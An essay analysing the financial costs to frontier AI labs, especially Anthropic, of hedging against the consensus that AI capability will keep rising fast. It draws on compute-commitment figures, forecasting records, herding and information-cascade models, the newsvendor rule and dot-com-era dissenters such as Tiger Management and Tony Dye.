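# The costs to a frontier AI lab of hedging against the consensus view of AI progress

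## What the consensus is and what it means to hedge against it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run the models. Most leading labs share the belief that capability will keep rising fast as compute grows, and that whoever invests early and heavily will win. That belief is the consensus view. A lab can act on it without reserve, or it can hedge, which means accepting some cost to protect itself in case the view is wrong or dangerous to act on.

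### Ordering ahead of demand

A lab has to commit to data center capacity well before it needs it, because someone must first find a site, secure power, put up the building and fill it with chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the lead time at "a year or two" in an early-2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Dario Amodei*. A lab therefore chooses next year's capacity by guessing next year's customer demand. If it overestimates demand, it loses money but has plenty of compute for research. An underestimate leaves it profitable but squeezes research, and any extra capacity it rents at short notice usually costs more.

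Anthropic is the clearest case because it filed a prospectus, the disclosure document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion in leases for capacity not yet in use, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), in the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 30, 2026.

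These are compute commitments, contracts to pay for capacity before the lab knows how much demand there will be. Anthropic's customers have mostly not made matching commitments. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

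The big technology companies are ordering on the same scale. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the little over $640 billion they expected in January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers. Those four companies and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years, according to *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times its figure a year before.

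Some of this is for these companies' ordinary cloud businesses rather than for training frontier models, but a good deal of it ends up with the labs. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August that about a third of the compute coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic, including compute that others build and rent to them.

### What the labs believe

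The consensus view bundles several claims, and a lab can hold one while doubting another.

The oldest claim is technical. In a 2017 internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", Amodei argued that clever methods matter little compared with raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that the model can keep getting better at. He told Patel that he still believes this. In pre-training, where a model learns from a huge body of text, results improve roughly with the logarithm of the training effort. He now sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets a score. Because each equal improvement requires multiplying the effort, spending has to grow exponentially to keep progress steady.

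A newer claim is that AI now speeds up AI development. The independent evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel (2026) reports both findings in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. METR's finding is stronger because it comes from outside the company, though well-scoped tasks exclude much of researchers' daily work.

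The consensus also holds that a lab that slows down will lose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the core business plan in the prospectus is to "close the loop", that is, to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. People who fear the race and would like the whole industry to slow down hold much the same belief. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework that could throttle development. The signatories said that competitive pressure stops any one lab from stepping back alone.

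### The other consensus

Most people outside the labs who made numerical forecasts of AI progress underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about timing, but a reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

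| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
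| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers took for the aggressive extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. (Events as a whole have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.)

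Todd gives two fairly mundane reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the curves by treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

This record should change a compute buyer's expectations about capability quite a lot, and those about money less. The rows in the table are not independent tests, because one burst of progress pushed all of them up. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is the one measure on which he may himself have been too optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026. Labs pay for their compute commitments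 out of revenue, and an 18-month record is short compared with contracts that run to 2045.

Some outsiders have meanwhile come to share the labs' view. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that current systems prove things without asking deep new questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs that, because a lab wants recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and it can test each one. This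 argument is decent for AI research but weaker for the rest of the economy, where results are harder to check. One reader who uses AI at work every day replied that he saw nothing of the kind, and Patel agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models' weakness at basic learning does hold down their productivity.

The most useful dissenter is Ege Erdil, partly because he works at Google DeepMind. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil argued with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, over whether AI could improve itself through better software alone. In that scenario, AI systems with a fixed stock of chips find ever more efficient ways to use them, and ten years of progress arrives in perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo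 puts it above 50%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is also close to the fast end. Absent a slowdown, he sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed, but he is doubtful about a feedback loop that runs on a fixed pool of compute. A lab that shared his doubt would still have good reason to buy chips, but less reason to fear that it could never catch a rival six months ahead.

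### Hedges, bets and their price

A lab can hedge against the consensus even if its leaders agree with it. Amodei is about 90% sure that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he has a 50/50 hunch that it will take only one to three years. He is much less sure how soon the revenue will follow, so Anthropic hedges by buying less compute than his technical forecast alone would justify.

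A hedge is a plan that does better than the consensus plan if the consensus is wrong and worse if it is right. For example, a lab could order a third less compute than its forecast implies. A contrarian bet, such as abandoning large language models for some other design, stakes the lab's whole strategy on the consensus being wrong.

Labs have four main ways to hedge:

- buying less compute;
- slowing their research;
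- holding back finished models and paying for safety work;
- backing a different technical route or a longer timeline.

Different hedges cover different dangers. Buying less compute protects a lab if progress or sales turn out slow. Slowing research and holding back models are mostly for the case where capability rises fast and the race itself causes harm. In that case, the labs would have been right about the pace of progress but wrong to think that early, heavy investment wins.

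Hedging against the consensus has two kinds of cost. The price of the hedge is what a lab gives up, compared with following the consensus, if the consensus proves right. The penalty for dissent is the extra cost that investors, staff, customers or governments impose on the lab for departing from the consensus, whether or not it was right to depart.

A small example shows how these work together. The payoffs are invented and the units do not matter.

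| | Progress is fast | Progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the consensus | 100 | −60 |
| Hedge | 60 | 10 |
| Hedge, and rivals take the customers | 20 | 10 |

Let p be the chance that progress is fast. Following the consensus is worth 100p − 60(1 − p) on average, or 160p − 60. Hedging is worth 60p + 10(1 − p), or 50p + 10. The two are equal when 110p = 70, so hedging is better whenever the chance of fast progress is below about 64%. The same threshold follows from comparing the outcomes directly, since hedging saves 70 if progress is slow and gives up 40 if it is fast, and 70 / (70 + 40) is about 64%.

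If customers in the fast case leave for whoever has the better model, the hedger earns 20 there instead of 60. The cost of the hedge doubles to 80, and the threshold falls to 70 / 150, or 47%. A chief executive who thinks the odds are even would hedge in the original case, where hedging is worth 35 to her and following is worth 20. Once rivals can take her customers, hedging is worth only 15 at the same odds, so she follows the consensus.

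A penalty for dissent also lowers the threshold. If nervous investors and departing staff make the hedger lose 10 more in both columns of the original case, it drops from 64% to 55%.

The size of the worst loss, however, favors hedging. A loss of 60 may ruin a company that cannot absorb it. If the slow case means ruin, and the owners count ruin as −200, the lab should hedge at any chance of fast progress below 84%, or below 72% if rivals take its customers. Google and Meta could cover the loss from a wrong guess with advertising profits. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and has promised to pay out about seven times that.

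## Why firms follow a consensus they doubt, and what happened to those that did not

The chief executive in the example above acts on her own estimate of the odds. Real chief executives also watch each other, so a company can end up spending as if the consensus were right while its managers privately doubt it. Economists call this herding, which means copying others despite private reasons to act differently. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews explanations based on managers' reputations, what firms learn by watching each other, and payoffs that depend on what other firms do. Each could apply to AI labs, though not equally well.

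### Sharing the blame

Keynes remarked in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models this incentive in managers who care what the labor market thinks of their skill. Under some conditions, the managers in the model ignore good private information and copy each other's investments.

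A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody, including the managers, knows which half. A skilled manager judges a new technology correctly 80% of the time, and an unskilled one 50% of the time. The same surprises mislead all skilled managers, so when one is wrong, they all are. Two managers, Ann and Ben, must each decide whether to invest, and Ben sees Ann's decision before making his own. Everyone later learns whether the technology paid off, and employers estimate how likely Ben is to be skilled, assuming that he and Ann each followed their own judgment.

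| Chance that Ben is skilled | Ben chose the same as Ann | Ben chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 46% | 13% |

If Ben is wrong and Ann is right, at least one of them is unskilled, probably Ben, because two skilled managers would have seen the same thing. If both are wrong, employers can believe that both are competent and that something unexpected happened.

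Now suppose that Ann invests and Ben's own judgment is that she shouldn't have. Their judgments are equally reliable, so he puts the chance of success at 50%. If he copies her, employers will on average put his chance of being skilled at about 56%, halfway between 65% and 46%. If he goes his own way, the average is 33%. He copies her, and nobody ever learns what he knew. Employers may see through this and ignore his agreement altogether, but that leaves him at the 50% he started with, which still beats 33%. (Keynes exaggerated a little by this arithmetic, since succeeding alone leaves Ben at 53% and failing in company at 46%.)

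Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a published comment on the model, showed that managers herd even without the shared surprise in all but degenerate cases. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it was essential. A manager who wants to look accurate picks whatever is most likely to be right. If the technology already looked fairly promising, Ann's decision makes it look better still, and Ben may still think it will probably succeed despite his doubts.

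There is some evidence that managers face this pressure. *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy* (Benner and Zenger, 2016) cites one study in which negative recommendations from stock analysts led to the dismissal of chief executives, and another in which companies responded to such recommendations by cutting investment in new technology or buying back their own shares. The second study should be applied to AI with caution, because the pressure in that case pushed companies away from new technology. The model also fits a hired executive better than a founder with voting control, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, whose board can't easily replace him for a mistake that other firms didn't make.

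### Learning from what other firms do

Firms can all make the same mistake even if nobody cares about reputation. Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year. This happens in an information cascade, when firms infer so much from earlier firms' choices that they ignore what they know themselves.

Suppose a new kind of data center is equally likely to be profitable or unprofitable. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. The firms decide one after another whether to build one, and each can see what the earlier firms did but not their test results.

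- Firm A gets a favorable result and builds. The others can infer its result from its choice.
- Firm B also gets a favorable result and builds. Had its result been unfavorable, the two would have canceled out, and B would have gone by its own test and stayed out. So the others can infer B's result too.
- Firm C gets an unfavorable result. It knows of two favorable ones, and each of those doubles the odds, because a favorable result is twice as likely if the centers are profitable (2/3) as if they are not (1/3). That makes the odds 4 to 1. C's own result halves them to 2 to 1, so C builds anyway.
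- Firm D learns nothing from C, which would have built whatever its test showed. D is therefore in the same position as C, and so is every firm after it.

A herd forms on the wrong side one time in five. The first two firms' tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and cancel out, and the next two firms start afresh, so the chance of a wrong herd is 1/9 divided by 5/9. If 101 firms pooled their tests and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

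The herd is also easy to break up. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of some thirty years of this research, lists the fragility of mass behavior and the complete blockage of learning among the main results. In the example, the odds stay at 4 to 1 even after fifty firms have built, because only the first two choices carried any information. If one firm published an unfavorable test, the odds would fall to 2 to 1. The next firm with an unfavorable test of its own would then face even odds and stay out.

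Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) put the same idea into a model of the whole economy. A new technology arrives, and nobody is sure how good it is. If investors start out too optimistic, each takes the others' heavy spending as a good sign, so investment climbs until the disappointing results become obvious. They offer the model as one explanation for why so many new technologies have brought an investment boom and then a severe downturn.

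AI labs only partly fit these assumptions. They publicize their data centers but keep private much of what they learn from their newest training runs, which are the conditions a cascade needs. But benchmark scores and revenue figures come out frequently. If the consensus about capability had been wrong, labs would have had many chances to find out over the past two years. Instead, Todd's comparison of forecasts showed that the doubters had to revise their views. No comparable public test yet shows whether revenue will hold up over compute contracts that run to 2045, so a mistaken cascade about money could last much longer than one about capability.

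### When waiting costs more than overspending

Chief executives usually give a simpler reason for spending. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said in 2024 that underinvesting was a "dramatically greater" risk for his company than overinvesting (quoted by the financial historian Edward Chancellor in a 2025 column in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun).

Zuckerberg made the case at more length in a September 2025 podcast interview, reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that a company that built on the assumption that superintelligence was five years away would be out of position for the most important technology in history if it proved possible in three. He also said that, judging by the railroads and the dot-com boom, a collapse was "definitely a possibility". Meta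 had recently committed at least $600 billion to US data centers and infrastructure through 2028.

A standard calculation for buying stock before demand is known shows that those two statements are compatible. Suppose demand for a lab's computing capacity is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 units. Each idle unit costs the lab 1, and each unit it lacks costs 3. The lab should keep adding capacity as long as three times the chance of needing the next unit is greater than the chance of leaving it idle. That is true up to 12.5 units, where the chance of needing another is 25%, so the lab orders a quarter more than its middle forecast of 10.

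A more doubtful chief executive expects demand of 4 to 12 units, with a middle forecast of 8. With the same costs, she orders 10. The more optimistic lab would also order 10 if idle units cost as much as missing ones, so the orders alone would not show which lab believed in the boom.

The cost of having too little capacity depends largely on what rivals do. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes a hypothetical owner of the world's only AI company who is certain that AI will matter as much as the internet. It would be sensible for that owner to build slowly, see what revenue comes in, and adjust the designs after learning how liquid cooling performs. Sequoia attributes the actual hurry to Microsoft, Amazon and Google each responding to the others' escalation, and to the fear that someone else will take the land, power and labor first. It concludes that optimism about AI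 explains only part of the pace of building, and that overbuilding may be rational as a defense.

Chancellor calls the cloud companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off investing no matter what the others do, though all might be better off if they all held back. He cites the European mobile phone industry in the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Operators bid for the radio spectrum that third-generation (3G) phones needed because they feared losing business to competitors that had it, and they ended up, in his words, "massively overpaying" in Britain and elsewhere. Recognizing that the price was too high did not by itself give an operator a better plan, because staying out meant leaving the new service to competitors.

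Pichai and Zuckerberg both had large budgets to defend, which is a reason to treat their statements with some caution. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival does not depend on AI, but called it an open question how far OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. For a lab in that position, idle capacity can threaten the whole company, and the ratio of 3 to 1 could easily be reversed.

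### Perhaps they just see the same evidence

Companies can make the same choice without copying each other. Devenow and Welch (1996), in a survey of herding in financial markets, noted that people who act independently will also move together if they all receive the same information. Shared information surely explains a good part of AI spending. The labs see similar gains from similar increases in compute, and the people who doubted those gains have so far made worse forecasts than those who expected them.

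Showing that a lab was herding would require evidence that it ordered more compute than its private forecast and its own costs could justify. Anthropic looks like a counterexample, since Amodei buys less compute than his technical forecast alone would imply. Sam Altman of OpenAI is a slightly better candidate for herding. Lazarus quotes him as saying that in bubbles "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", and that AI shows many of the signs. But a chief executive who thinks there is a bubble and spends anyway may believe, like Zuckerberg, that being late is worse. Of the three mechanisms, unequal losses has the most direct evidence in AI, although most of it consists of executives' statements about themselves.

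### Unusual companies on the stock market

The broadest evidence on what happens to companies that go their own way comes from the US stock market. Todd Zenger, a professor of business strategy, became interested in the question in 1999, when a former student sent him a report on Monsanto by an analyst at the brokerage PaineWebber. Monsanto was then in three industries: drugs, agricultural chemicals and agricultural biotechnology. The analyst wrote that valuing the company properly required experts in all three, and that even coordinating their schedules took a lot of effort. The analyst expected few other brokerages to bother, so Monsanto would probably have to change its structure.

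Litov, Moreton and Zenger (2012), in *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox*, tested whether this was a general problem. According to Zenger (2013), in *Strategy*, they studied all 7,630 companies publicly traded in the United States between 1985 and 2007. They rated a company as more unusual the further its mix of sales across official industry categories differed from the average for its industry. They then counted how many analysts covered each company and how many other companies those analysts covered.

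Fewer analysts followed unusual companies, and those who did covered fewer companies overall, which suggests that the work was harder. Unusual companies were worth more on average, but the premium was smaller than it would have been with more coverage. Benner and Zenger call this a "discounted premium". A strategy that is hard for rivals to copy is often hard for investors to value, so managers who care about today's share price have a reason to choose a more ordinary one.

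Other work supports parts of this. *Product Market Uniqueness, Organizational Form and Stock Market Valuations* (Hoberg and Phillips, 2014) measured uniqueness from the words companies use to describe their products and also found that more unusual firms had higher valuations than their peers. *Corporate strategy uniqueness, analyst herding, and financing constraints* (2020) reports that analysts herd more when they cover companies with unusual strategies. That would make the market's opinion of such a company less informative than the number of analysts suggests.

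In Zenger's account of the dot-com years, analysts had no profits to judge companies by, so they relied on the few things they could measure, above all website visits. This pushed managers to chase traffic before they had worked out how to make money from it. After the crash, companies with good strategies also sold at sharp discounts for a long time, because investors found it hard to tell them from the rest. A company that had doubted the boom could therefore survive it and still wait years to be rewarded.

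These studies are encouraging for dissenters in general, but they apply less well to a frontier lab. The average value may be higher partly because companies whose unusual strategies failed early left the market and so contributed few years of data. The discount arises because an unusual mix of businesses takes more effort to analyze, whereas a lab that ordered a third less compute would be, if anything, easier to analyze than its rivals. The discount is more relevant to a lab that backs a technical design no analyst knows how to assess.

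### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Hedge funds give a sharper test, because a manager who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it and see the result within months. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) followed 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the shareholdings that large investment managers must report to the US regulator every quarter. It looked at the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. Those shares roughly quadrupled in the two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of that year.

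Even sophisticated investors held such shares. At the peak, hedge funds had 31% of their stock portfolios in these shares, which made up 21% of the market. The quarterly reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a share will fall, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also studied the funds' returns and found that short positions did not offset the exposure to technology.

The managers seem to have timed their technology trades with skill. Their holdings fell from 0.54% of the technology companies' shares one quarter before each stock's price peaked to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter. With only twelve quarters of data, some of that could be luck, but they had no such success with their other shares.

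During the dot-com bubble, a hedge fund that knew prices were too high still had a good reason to buy. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq stocks were worth over $5 trillion in 1999, so no single fund could bring prices down. A fund that sold early would lose out until enough others sold too. Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu later found that hedge funds had bought more aggressively than any other type of institution as prices rose, and concluded that the evidence fitted this explanation.

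Julian Robertson's firm, Tiger Management, sold almost all its technology shares in 1999, and its clients began to leave. In October it raised the notice they had to give from three months to six, but its offshore fund still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that the fund would close, and he gained almost nothing from having been right about the bubble.

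George Soros's firm had doubts as well. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, bet in the spring of 1999 that the internet bubble would burst, and lost money when it kept growing. In the third quarter the firm raised the technology share of its portfolio from under 20% to about 60%, and new money came in. When the crash came, the firm still held a lot of technology stocks and clients pulled money out, but it survived. Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete figures on client money for only these two managers, so the contrast illustrates the argument but is only a weak test of it.

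Funds that specialized in short selling had better timing. They made no particular bet against technology until July 1999 but had a large one in place by the peak. They succeeded by dissenting late, which requires either luck or a good sense of when everyone else will give up. These funds held only about 0.3% of hedge fund assets.

A lab cannot count on following a consensus it distrusts and getting out in time. The hedge funds replaced about a quarter of their shares every three months, but Anthropic's compute contracts run for many years. A lab that wanted to leave such a contract early would have to find somebody to take over its capacity, probably when other labs were trying to do the same.

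Studies disagree on whether hedge funds that invest differently from their peers do better in ordinary times. CXO Advisory summarizes a study of 2,767 funds between 1994 and 2007 in which the most distinctive fifth earned 10.2% a year after adjusting for risk, against 3.6% for the least distinctive fifth. A later paper, *The role of strategy distinctiveness in hedge fund performance*, whose abstract Opalesque published in 2017, used a different measure of distinctiveness and found the opposite. It attributed this to unusual funds tending to take more risk.

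### Dr Doom

In Britain, the best-known doubter of the same boom was Tony Dye, whom the press called "Dr Doom". He was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of four firms that dominated British pension fund management, and oversaw more than £60 billion in the mid-1990s. According to the Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008), he began to call shares too expensive in 1995, when the FTSE 100 index was approaching 4,000. By 1996 he was moving large sums of clients' money into cash. The index kept rising, to nearly 7,000 at the end of 1999, and that year Phillips & Drew ranked 66th out of 67 British institutional fund managers for performance.

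*Tony Dye RIP*, a blog post that quotes the Telegraph's obituary, estimates that Dye's clients missed about £8.5 billion of gains and that the money his firm managed fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion. The missed gains were the cost of the hedge while the boom lasted, but the firm also lost clients because it had dissented. Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, points out that after such a public stand, the firm could not start buying technology shares without losing all credibility.

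Dye left in early 2000. According to the Independent's obituary, the firm sacked him. Dye told Coggan that he left partly by choice and was partly pushed out. Phillips & Drew's chairman told Marshall, in *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, that Dye had recognized it was time to move on, and that the firm would have liked to keep him in another senior role. The market turned within a month. Phillips & Drew, which had not yet had time to change its portfolio, rose quickly from the bottom of the pension fund rankings to the top.

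Dye was right that shares were too expensive, but he was about five years early. Stock markets around the world lost more than half their value over the next three years, and a fall of that size from just under 7,000 would take the FTSE 100 below its level when he first gave his warning. Former colleagues told Marshall that the firm became pessimistic too soon and then would not adjust when prices moved against it. Their criticism seems fair. Dye had taken something close to a contrarian bet with other people's pensions, and with a smaller holding of cash the firm might have lost fewer clients and still benefited in the crash.

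He started a hedge fund in March 2001, which had returned 32.8% by the end of 2004 and grew to about $400 million, but it had shrunk to $70 million by the time he stepped back in 2007. In 2002 he predicted that British house prices would soon fall by at least 30%, but they had not done so when he died in March 2008. The Swiss bank UBS, which owned Phillips & Drew, had dropped both the firm's name and its investment approach within three years of his departure, according to Khan Phillips.

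Barton Biggs of Morgan Stanley had an easier time. He warned in 1997 that internet stocks would "come to a very bad end", and later wrote that he took a lot of grief for being too early. But he stayed at the bank until he retired in 2003, at 70, according to MoneyWeek's *Barton Biggs*. Biggs was best known for his published predictions, which clients could ignore if they disagreed, whereas Dye's clients had to watch their money sit in cash while other people's doubled. A lab's chief executive who voices doubts in interviews is in much the same position as Biggs, and would be in a position like Dye's only after ordering fewer chips.

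Tiger, Dye, Biggs and the phone companies all belong to the same few years, so they are closer to one episode than to four independent ones. People also remember them because the crash came. Investors who sat out a boom that turned out to be justified lost their clients too, but were rarely written about with admiration. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often dissenters are right. They do show that clients can leave before a bubble bursts, so a dissenter needs funding that won't be withdrawn in the meantime.

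Zenger advises managers whose strategies the market undervalues to explain them better or, if that fails, to find more patient owners. His example is Georgia-Pacific, which the Financial Times described as an awkward mix of assets and whose shares traded well below the value of its parts. Koch Industries took it private in 2005, buying it at a discount because other investors had not wanted to do the work of valuing it. Georgia-Pacific's managers could then carry on with their strategy without persuading the stock market each quarter.

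## Buying less compute than the consensus forecast implies

A lab can hedge most directly by ordering less compute than its forecast implies. How much less it should order depends on what ordering too much or too little would cost.

### The newsvendor rule

The earlier calculation, in which a missing unit of capacity cost a lab three times as much as an idle one, is an example of the newsvendor rule. The rule is named after newspaper sellers, who have to buy the day's papers before they know how many people will want one.

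Let Cu be what the lab loses on each unit of compute it lacks, and Co what it loses on each unit that sits idle. One more unit saves Cu if customers turn out to need it and wastes Co if they don't. Those expected amounts balance, and the lab should stop adding units, when the probability that it has enough capacity is

Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a unit costs 1 and earns 2.4 when a customer uses it. Each unit the lab is short loses it 1.4 in profit, and each idle unit loses the 1 it paid. The rule gives 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%, so the lab should order slightly more than its median forecast. The table shows how the best order size changes with the lab's circumstances, assuming demand is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30 units.

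| Situation | Cu | Co | Target chance of having enough | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle compute is a pure loss | 1.4 | 1 | 58% | 21.7 |
| Idle compute is worth 0.4 for research | 1.4 | 0.6 | 70% | 24.0 |
| The lab can rent at short notice for 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 38% | 17.5 |
| Overordering could bankrupt the lab | 1.4 | 4 | 26% | 15.2 |
| Bankruptcy risk, and the lab can rent | 0.6 | 4 | 13% | 12.6 |

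Fear of bankruptcy, represented as a loss of 4 per idle unit, cuts the lab's order from 22 units to about 15, although its demand forecast is unchanged. Using the same loss for every idle unit is crude, because the first few only reduce profits, while bankruptcy comes suddenly once enough units are idle.

Renting compute at short notice has a similar effect. A lab that can rent a missing unit for 1.6 still makes the sale, so buying too little costs it only the extra 0.6. This works as long as somebody has spare capacity to rent out. If a shortage pushes the rental price up to 2.4, renting gains the lab nothing and the answer goes back to 58%.

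Research is a reason to order more compute, since a lab can train models on whatever customers don't want. A lab that expects AI to speed up its own development might value spare compute at nearly what it paid. Co, the cost of ordering too much, is then close to zero, and the lab should order almost as much as it can afford. Two labs with identical sales forecasts could therefore place very different orders if they disagree about the value of extra research.

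### Why Amodei ordered less

In a December 2025 interview with DealBook, Amodei stressed that Anthropic was scaling its compute more responsibly than its competitors. Two months later, Patel asked him how this fitted with his belief that a "country of geniuses" might be one to three years away.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then, or about $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the annual compute bill. He chose to plan for hundreds of billions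 instead, and accepted that Anthropic could not serve every customer if revenue kept growing tenfold.

Patel objected that a lab with a country of geniuses could set them to work on AI research. Amodei replied that research improves with the logarithm of compute. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a lab's compute multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and the money might do more good elsewhere. He asked whether $1 trillion a year would buy much more progress than $300 billion. Patel said that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei granted some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. His answer holds only if the competitor runs out of money before its lead becomes decisive, and he did not show that it would.

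He also gave a simple model of how labs make money. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. With his numbers, if demand were a third lower than expected, the lab would take in $100 billion and break even, but it would have $67 billion of compute for research. If demand were 40% higher than expected, it would make a profit of $110 billion but have only $30 billion of compute left for research. So a lab that makes more profit than it expected has bought too little compute.

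Amodei complained that some rivals were "YOLOing" and hadn't worked through the risks on a spreadsheet. He didn't name them, and he had an interest in making a smaller budget sound deliberate. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure with what larger companies intended to spend in 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. But Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The plan therefore committed Anthropic to investing more than five times its annual revenue, which is cautious only in comparison with a forecast of tenfold growth.

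### More customers than compute

Demand exceeded the compute Anthropic had ordered almost immediately. According to Epoch AI, the company's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025. In February, Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. By Anthropic's developer conference in the spring, he was saying that the company could grow 80-fold in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*.

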